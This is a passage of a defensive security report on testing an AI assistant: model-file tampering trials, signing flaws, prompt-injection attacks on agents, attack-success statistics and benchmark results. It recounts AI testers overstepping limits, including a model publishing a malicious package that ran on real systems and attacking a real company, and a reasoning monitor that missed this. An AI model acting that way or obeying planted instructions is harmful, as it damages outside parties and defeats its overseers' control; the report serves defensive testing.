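The team then writes down the starting access, the goal, the rules of engagement, the evidence to collect and a stopping rule:

```
TRIAL: altered model file
Starting access   Write access to the model store, as an operations engineer has
Goal              The test server loads a changed model and answers one question
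Rules             Copies only; no real contracts or keys; no outside connections;
                  the head of security knows, the staff on duty do not
Evidence          Digests before and after, verifier output, server log, alerts,
                  and the time of each
Stopping rule     Stop when the server answers, after two hours, or at once
                  if anything outside the test environment changes
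```

The company should give the testers their starting access instead of making them break in for it. If they spent two days failing to get into the model store, the trial would not test the signature check.

Time to detection runs from the change to the first alert that identifies the altered artefact. The team should record separately when a person understood the alert and when the tampering stopped having any effect. A check that runs only at loading can't detect a change until the next load. If the server loads the model once a week and the file changes at a random moment, detection takes three and a half days on average. Adding an hourly check of the disk would cut the average to 30 minutes.

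Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single exercise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests turning every successful attack into an automated test that each new release must pass. This suits tampering trials particularly well, because a script can change a byte and check whether the server starts.

### Seven harmless trials

Before each trial, the server must load the untouched artefact. A verifier that rejected everything would otherwise pass all seven.

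| Trial | Expected result | What a failure reveals | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered file | Server refuses to load and names the file | The manifest omits the file, or nothing runs the check | From the change to the alert |
| 2. Missing signature | Server refuses | The verifier treats absence as success | From the attempt to load |
| 3. Valid signature by the wrong identity | Server refuses, although the signature is valid | The verifier accepts any signer, or too many | From the attempt to load; for a public log, from the log entry |
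| 4. Old signed version | Server refuses, because this is not the approved digest | The check covers the signer but not the version | From the swap; "not detected" if time runs out |
| 5. File changed after verification | Server uses the bytes it checked, or the change fails | The server reads the file a second time | From the swap |
| 6. Unapproved prompt change | Assistant refuses to start with the new prompt | Somebody can edit prompts outside the signed manifest | From saving the edit |
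| 7. Simulated stolen release token | Server refuses the image, even if the registry accepted it | The right to upload is enough to change production | From first use to the alert, then until the token stops working |

A refusal without an alert is only a partial success, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

The altered-file trial should include a variant in which the team adds a file to the model folder, since some verifiers can ignore unsigned files. The missing-signature trial should include one in which the team removes the build record but leaves another type of attestation, such as a signed test score. OSV's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) records that GitHub's verification tool, from version 2.49.0 until the repair in 2.67.0, could return a success code when it had found no attestation. A deployment script that relied on this code could have let a malicious artefact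 through. But according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025), this happened only if the artefact had an attestation of a different type from the one requested, so a team that deleted every attestation would have seen a correct refusal and missed the flaw.

Sigstore's Cosign tool had a similar fault until 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-39395* (2026), Cosign did not check the attestation's type for bundles in the newer format.

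For the wrong-identity trial, the team can sign an altered copy with a test account. It should use a private installation of Sigstore or a stored key, because entries in the public log are permanent. The team can also try the right name from a different identity provider, or the right repository but an unapproved branch. Companies may not check the branch, because doing so can raise many alerts. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared successive releases of packages with keyless signatures. A rule requiring exactly the same signing identity each time raised an alert for 75.8 percent of packages, largely because the identity includes the branch or tag. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the figure to 13.9 percent, but it also allows signatures from any branch. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and still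 checking the branch for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

The team should also attach a log entry that belongs to another artefact. NVD's *CVE-2026-22703* describes how Cosign accepted this mismatch before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. An attacker still needed the victim's identity or key, but could then sign without leaving a log entry that the victim would find. A company with its own certificate authority should also test an expired issuing certificate, because Docker's *CVE-2026-24122* reports that Cosign could treat one as valid. This flaw did not affect users of the public Sigstore service. In all four flaws, the cryptography was sound, but the program skipped or mishandled a related comparison.

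In the old-version trial, the testers restore an earlier model folder with its original signature, so only the company's record of approved digests can block the old version. They should then try to edit that record with the same starting access.

A test that swaps a file after verification must make the swap before the server loads the file. This gap may last less than a second, and a swap that comes too late looks like a successful defence, so the team can build a pause into the test server between checking and loading. When the defence fails, the verifier will still have logged a success, so the evidence must include a digest of the bytes that the server loaded.

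In the prompt trial, the testers delete "only" from "Send contracts only to addresses in the staff directory". They make this edit separately through the code repository, the administration page and the server's disk. They should also make similar harmless edits to the wrapper and its configuration file, as in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*.

The stolen-token trial uses a token with the same rights as the real one, but only over a test registry. In the easier version, the testers upload an image that they built elsewhere, and the server should refuse it because it has no provenance from the company's build job. In the harder version, they use the token to start a copy of the release job on altered source code. The signature is then genuine, as it was in the October attack on LiteLLM. Okafor (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*,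 points out that verification establishes who signed but not under what conditions. The testers should therefore expect the signature check to pass, and check whether the approval rule or a comparison of the source repository stops the release. At the end, they try the token again to confirm that the staff revoked it.

### How often signatures are present, valid and checked

Santos-Grueiro's study, which covers five package registries up to September 2026, is the most recent broad measurement. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, 51.4 percent of popular packages and 25.9 percent of randomly chosen ones had keyless-signed provenance. The samples included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so the share among all packages is probably lower. On RubyGems, 5.9 percent of sampled releases had keyless signatures, and on Maven Central 0.1 percent did, though Maven Central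 requires a conventional signature on every file.

Signing has become more common on PyPI. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that only about 4 percent of PyPI projects listed a signature, and a 2023 finding that many signatures there were unusable, for example because the public key was missing. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 40 percent of PyPI packages had at least one release with an attestation. The size of the increase is uncertain because the samples and the kinds of signature differ.

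Much less is known about how often anyone checks signatures. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05 percent of image downloads from Docker Hub used Docker Content Trust, its ten-year-old system for verifying images. Docker later explained that users had to switch the system on and that an ordinary download never contacted the signature service. The figure covers only this system, which Docker was about to retire, and excludes people who verify images with Cosign. Still, it shows that signing may achieve little if checking is optional.

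A check can also be too crude. The package installer pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one had. Santos-Grueiro replayed it on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence. In most of these 15 cases, they could have used provenance from their own repository, because the rule checks that provenance exists but not whose it is. A strict one-day delay before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41.

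The rule also blocked legitimate software, including the latest version of 1.6 percent of popular packages and 7.6 percent of recently updated ones. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Of the 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, 37.1 percent had exempted some releases from it. The company's red team should therefore read the list of exceptions before trying more sophisticated attacks, and should include an urgent but legitimate fix in its tests. If the check blocks that fix, somebody will eventually add an exception that an attacker can also use.

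Almost no public measurement of this kind seems to exist for model signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* comes closest with its test of partial signing, but it did not measure the attack against a signature over the whole release. No published exercise appears to report how often working model servers refuse altered, unsigned or outdated models, or how long staff take to notice, so the company has to measure both itself.

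### Tests of build systems

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that attacks on whole systems work better than attacks on the model alone. In one case, an AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A crafted video file could make the service request internal resources that the attacker was not allowed to reach. Microsoft's engineers updated the program and isolated it from the network. The report draws on unusually wide experience, but it gives no success rates, and none of its five case studies tests a signature.

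Researchers have studied build systems more closely, especially those in which an AI agent reviews proposed code changes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) scanned 13,392 such workflows, the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. It reported 519 potential flaws through which outsiders' text could steer an agent, and confirmed 496 as exploitable. The scanner's warnings were therefore nearly always right, but these figures don't show how many flaws it missed.

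In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested live workflows with agents from four providers. For each run, their program created a temporary repository, submitted an attack, inspected what had changed, and deleted everything. Every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The worst attacks used the instruction files that coding agents read as project policy. An outsider could include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent obeyed it while reviewing the change, before anyone had accepted it. If the company's own build system uses a coding agent, an outsider could make an unapproved prompt change this way, and the company's testers could easily overlook that route.

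The results apply to workflows that run without a person's approval. Requiring approval blocks the attacks as long as the person rejects malicious contributions. The researchers had also changed one trigger in the Gemini workflow to make secrets available to outside contributions.

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how much a simulation would have missed. They tried 69 possible attacks in three existing test suites that simulate an agent's tools. In live runs, 14 of the attacks worked. One suite, AgentDojo, predicted only four of these, and the other two predicted none. One successful attack depended on a token that a standard GitHub step had left in a settings file, which the simulations did not contain. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that the real infrastructure blocked. None of the suites was designed for build systems, but these results are a strong reason to run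 the company's trials on a copy of the real pipeline.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now carry out many security tests themselves. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), agents and human professionals tested a live university network. A researcher watched every session and could stop an agent in three independent ways: ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection.

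Agents are harder to keep within bounds than ordinary testing tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that an operator can know a traditional tool's possible actions in advance, whereas an agent's decisions and their effects are open-ended. Written rules help somewhat. The instructions for agents in *ATOBench* (2026) limit them to one web address, forbid destructive actions and bulk data theft, and require concrete evidence for each finding. They also tell agents to treat everything the target returns as evidence and never as instructions.

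However, rules in a prompt cannot force an agent to stay within the agreed scope. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that an agent can follow a redirect to an out-of-scope system, and that the client may discover this only from the final report. It also criticises the usual benchmarks for measuring whether an agent succeeds but not whether it stayed within its authorisation. The company should enforce the scope in the network, where the agent cannot reinterpret it.

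Permission separates a red team from an attacker, whatever the tester calls itself. In February 2026, a bot named hackerbot-claw attacked the build systems of public projects. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the bot described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted. One belonged to Trivy, the scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM the following month. Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026) found that the bot used five techniques and stole a token with write permission. OpenSSF treated the campaign as a real attack and issued a high-severity warning (Robinson, 2026).

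None of these studies measures how well agents test signature checks. An ordinary script is the better tool for the seven trials, because the steps are fixed and the company wants the same test after every release. An agent is more useful for finding routes that nobody listed, such as a forgotten page where employees can still edit the system prompt.

### When a test reaches real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were in scope.

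In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's set-up guide, which told employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. The model registered an account on the real PyPI and published a malicious package under that name. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's infrastructure.

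In another test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching old records, but only in July, up to three months after they happened. The two affected organisations that it could reach by then had not noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had reason to think that everything they saw was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the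 time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models said each time that they thought the setting was simulated. Anthropic made this assessment itself, but it has agreed to an outside investigation by the research group METR.

In tests, Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because that reasoning led it to classify everything as not real. Supervisors of an AI tester should therefore watch its connections and actions rather than rely on its account of them.

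Internet access can be dangerous even when testers grant it deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers connected it to the internet. Isolation can also fail. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened after OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment.

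The company's trials need no internet access. The testers can use a private package index and a private registry, and give fictional companies addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register. Before each session, they should try to reach an outside site from the test machine and continue only if the attempt fails. Test packages should only write a marker to a log, and the environment should hold no working keys, so that an artefact or an agent that escapes can do little harm.

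## Red-team tests of the defences against exfiltration

Tests of the defences against exfiltration measure how often attacks succeed, because a language model may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. The success rate depends on who attacks, how many attempts they get and which tools the model has. In a tampering test, by contrast, a single failure reveals a fault, because a server should refuse an altered file every time.

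### A test with marked data

For the company's assistant, the basic test could look like this:

```
Marked data    A fake contract with a random code that exists nowhere else
Attacker       Writes the text of one supplier document and controls nothing else
User           Asks an ordinary question that makes the assistant read the document
Destination    A mailbox and a web server that the testers run in the test network
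Success        The code arrives at the destination
```

The testers should count an attack as successful only if the code reaches its destination. If they judged by the assistant's answer, they would miss attacks like EchoLeak, in which the answer looked normal. Counting every attempted e-mail to an outside address would include those that the list of approved recipients had blocked. The testers should also search for translated, encoded or split versions of the code, because a model can alter it before sending it.

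The test needs two control runs. In one, the document contains no planted instruction, and the code should not leak. In the other, the testers switch off the defences and openly ask the assistant to send the code. If the assistant can't send it even then, the absence of leaks under attack is not evidence that the defences work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL was measured, has a similar check.

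It also helps to record how far each run got. Here is an invented example:

```
Runs                                                 300
Assistant retrieved the planted document             240
Model tried to e-mail the code to the testers         12
Approved-recipient list stopped the e-mail            12
Code arrived                                           0
```

No data got out, but the model followed the instruction in 5 percent of the runs in which it read the document. The company was therefore relying on the list, which these runs tested only 12 times. The list refused correctly each time, but at 95 percent confidence it could still fail up to 22 percent of the time. A script that sends thousands of forbidden tool calls straight to the application would test the list much more thoroughly, without a model.

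### Attack success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

A published attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A rate of 1 percent could mean that 1 percent of single attempts succeeded, or that in 1 percent of scenarios an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

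Exfiltration may still be possible even if every attempt in a red-team test fails. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so 300 failures with no successes still allow a true success rate of up to about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Testers would need about 3,000 failures with no successes to lower this limit to 0.1 percent, and the limit would still apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

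### Why attempts are seldom independent

Suppose the testers wrote 30 planted texts and ran each one ten times. If each text gave the same result every time, they would have 30 independent observations instead of 300. If all 30 texts failed to cause a leak, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Success rates also differ between scenarios. If half the scenarios have a success rate of 2 percent per attempt and the other half are impossible to break, the average is 1 percent. But after 100 attempts at each, the attacker will have broken about 43 percent of the scenarios, not the 63 percent in the table.

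In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how repeated attempts affect an attacker's chance of hijacking an AI agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that used planted text to try to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

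Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar result. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 17.8 percent of single attempts and in 78.6 percent of cases by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6 percent.

Attempts can also depend on one another, because an attacker who sees why one text failed can write a better one. The hundredth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and testers should report the share of scenarios broken at least once as well as the share of successful attempts.

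### From AgentDojo to attacks built for one model

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. An agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, where it encounters text planted in, for example, an e-mail or a file. A program then checks the final state of the simulation, such as whether the agent sent an e-mail or transferred money. This is more reliable than asking a second language model whether the attack worked. *AgentDojo* acknowledged that its attacks and defences were relatively simple. It also suggested adding images and limiting the length or format of the planted text, since real attackers may face such limits.

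CAISI repaired faults in some scenarios and added tasks with more serious consequences, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. It then tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested the attacks on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

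The model is now old, but the comparison is still useful because only the attack changed. A company relying on the first figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of seven. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

CAISI warns against relying on average success rates. The most harmful of its five tasks was to make the agent e-mail out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. This attack rarely succeeded, but one success would do far more damage than many harmless e-mails to a stranger. The assistant's testers should likewise report separate success rates for extracting a single contract clause and for extracting the whole contract list.

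### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run competitions in which the public attacks AI agents for prize money. In one competition, in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that over 62,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed at least once in every type of scenario it faced.

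| Goal of the attack | Attacker types into the chat | Attacker plants text in outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Carry out a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text was much more effective than direct requests, which matters for an assistant that reads suppliers' documents. However, these rates are shares of user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. The overall rate was 12.7 percent of sessions but only about 3.4 percent of attempts.

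The organisers also built a benchmark from attacks that had already worked. Models failed in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios when tested with ten. Those figures apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection of proven attacks.

A later competition focused on planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

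A skilled attacker who already has good material can exceed the attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single message. They call the rates an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but the rates also include clumsy attempts and beginners' experiments. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks collected from all the models, the attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, five times the rate for that model in the competition.

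In the reruns, the 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The competition's organisers published only 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they did not work on any closed model. A company that tried them on a hosted model would probably see a success rate near zero and learn almost nothing. The full set, which the organisers offer to run on request, would be a far better test.

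### Attackers who adapt to a defence

The competitions mainly compared models, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop planted instructions and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

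The automated attacks repeat a cycle in which a program proposes several texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. One version trains a language model to write better attacks, and another keeps mutating the most successful texts. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 people.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the input with special symbols so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. The automated search raised the success rate above 95 percent for both defences, and human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Many attacks present the malicious task as a necessary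 step towards what the user wants, so reminding the model of the user's request doesn't help much.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how little it would take to break each defence. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company would normally combine several. Their results are strong evidence against treating any of these defences as sufficient, but they don't show that a typical criminal would succeed 90 percent of the time.

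Fixed lists remain useful because they are easy to run and give every version of a system the same test, which helps developers notice when an assistant starts failing attacks that it resisted last month. But a developer can train a model or tune a filter on a known list without making it safer against new attacks, and the result also depends on how the list is worded. For example, *The Framing Gap* (2026) planted a confidential value and tried to get models to reveal it. A rule against disclosing the value "in any form" cut the attack success rate from 31.9 percent to zero, but the rate was 48.8 percent with a rule that named particular forbidden behaviours and omitted this phrase. Somebody who tested only the first rule against a fixed list could easily have concluded that a sentence in the prompt had solved the problem.

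Automated attackers can try thousands of variations overnight, but they need a clear score to improve on. People are slower and more expensive, and their skill varies a lot, but they can notice an unusual route, such as a shared document that nobody had counted as an output channel. For the assistant, it would make sense to run a fixed list of attacks on every release, an automated attacker whenever the model or a defence changes, and a human exercise once or twice a year.

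### Results for leading models in late 2026

Developers now publish some of these measurements in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 is especially useful because it reports tests with both a fixed list of attacks and a trained attacker. The list contains 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, in 37 scenarios. The trained attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

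| Model, with thinking on | Fixed list: broken within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken | Shade, with extra detectors: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% |

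Fable 5.1 was the best model tested on the fixed list. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, 9.2 percent of the time within 15 attempts, and the rate for most others was between 24 and 53 percent. Against Shade, however, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 and much worse than Sonnet 5. Shade's focus on coding agents doesn't explain the difference alone, because attackers broke Fable 5.1 only 0.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts in the fixed list's coding scenarios. A buyer using only the fixed list would have ranked the models wrongly for a setting in which attackers can practise.

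Shade's figures also have limits. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker could rarely do. But Shade trained against earlier Claude models and did not adapt to the new ones, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better. The successes were also concentrated in certain scenarios. Nine scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts on Fable 5.1, and even one such scenario would be unlikely if every attempt had an independent 9.26 percent chance of success.

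The extra detectors inspect tool results before the model acts on them. They cut the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but Shade still broke 18 scenarios.

Results for the same model can differ widely. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card reported an attack success rate of 0.41 percent for Fable 5 against an adaptive attacker in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card reports 9.70 percent without the detectors. The attacker, scenarios or safeguards may have differed, so the increase isn't evidence that the model got worse. Rates from different cards should be compared only when the test conditions match.

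PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, covers newer models and longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals include stealing data, running ransomware and manipulating systems.

| Model | Attack success rate | Published margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
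| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The large gaps between models are convincing, but the order at the top is less certain. All the published rates are multiples of 1/210, which suggests 210 runs per model, perhaps 42 cases run five times each. The margins of error are close to those expected from about 200 independent runs. If the five runs of a case usually ended the same way, the true margins could be about twice as wide, and the ranges for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 would overlap. PromptArmor sells security services and designed the attacks itself, so it has an interest in finding high rates. Still, its benchmark is a useful check on the developers' own figures, because none of the 22 models scored zero.

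### Measuring usefulness as well as security

An assistant that refuses every request leaks no data but also completes no tasks, so a test should report at least three figures: the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The second figure matters because an attack can disrupt the user's work even if no data leaks.

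*INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures all three. Attacks reduced task completion across model families, with effects that varied considerably between tasks. On average, a language model judged 19.6 percent of the attacked runs to be compromised, compared with 15.4 percent under fixed rules. This gap of about four points is larger than some of the differences between leading models in other tests, so models can be compared meaningfully only if the same judge scores them all. For the assistant, checking whether a marked code arrives avoids most of this disagreement.

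Security and usefulness should also be measured on the same tasks. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a version of CaMeL for several cooperating agents. In one benchmark, no attack succeeded. In a different benchmark, the system's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards. These results are not enough to determine how many tasks the system would complete in the first benchmark.

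The company should choose the ordinary tasks from its employees' real requests and replace any confidential details. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 2 to 1 percent but blocks one in ten legitimate contracts. Employees may start pasting contract text into their questions, which could bypass the filter. A filter that blocked one contract in 1,000 for the same gain would be much easier to justify.

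### Why results may not carry over to other tools

In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 described by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through the screen and the attacker had 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in most cases, and in 57.1 percent even with safeguards. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that clicks through websites.

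No setting is always the safest. In the 2026 competition, agents with ordinary tools had the highest overall failure rate, at 4.82 percent, followed by computer use at 3.13 percent and coding at 2.51 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed almost twice as often in computer use as with ordinary tools (16.2 percent against 8.9 percent). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than the other scenarios did. If so, the coding rate is low partly because the models were familiar with similar scenarios, and an unusual tool could raise it.

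Tools differ in what they return, how much of it an attacker controls and what the model can do next. The assistant's document store returns short passages, so a long planted text may arrive in pieces, whereas the web tool returns whole pages. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) shows a good way to test such differences. It tests 13 models on the same four sets of AgentDojo tasks, with two entry points for an attack, and scores every run by the same rules. The company could likewise use the same questions and marked code while moving the planted text from a contract to an e-mail and then to a web page.

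### What a low rate means for the assistant

Suppose a test finds that 0.1 percent of planted texts make the assistant leak a contract. A single attempt by one supplier carries little risk, but if an attacker sends the same e-mail to 1,000 employees whose assistants all read it, at least one success is more likely than not, provided the attempts are roughly independent. The company needs to estimate how many hostile texts the assistant will read before somebody notices and stops the attack.

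The tests let the attacker see the company's system prompt, watch the tool calls and make 200 attempts without raising an alarm, which a stranger usually can't do. But suppliers may learn how the assistant behaves from its replies, and an attacker can practise on their own copy of the same open-weight model. If the test assumes that attackers know nothing, the company will have to repeat it after its prompts first leak.

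The approved-recipient list blocks e-mails to unknown addresses whatever the model does, so the red team should spend most of its time on what the rules allow. It could play an approved supplier and try to obtain a competitor's prices, or look for a permitted website that logs the URLs requested from it. In those tests, the whole attack may succeed as often as the model follows planted instructions.

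The result also holds only for the model tested. On PromptArmor's benchmark, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro failed more often than Kimi K3, and *INFUSE* found a higher rate for GPT-5 (26.3 percent) than for the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4 percent). An upgrade that improves the assistant's answers can therefore make the assistant easier to attack. The company should rerun the marked-data tests before it switches models and whenever a provider announces a change to a model behind the gateway.
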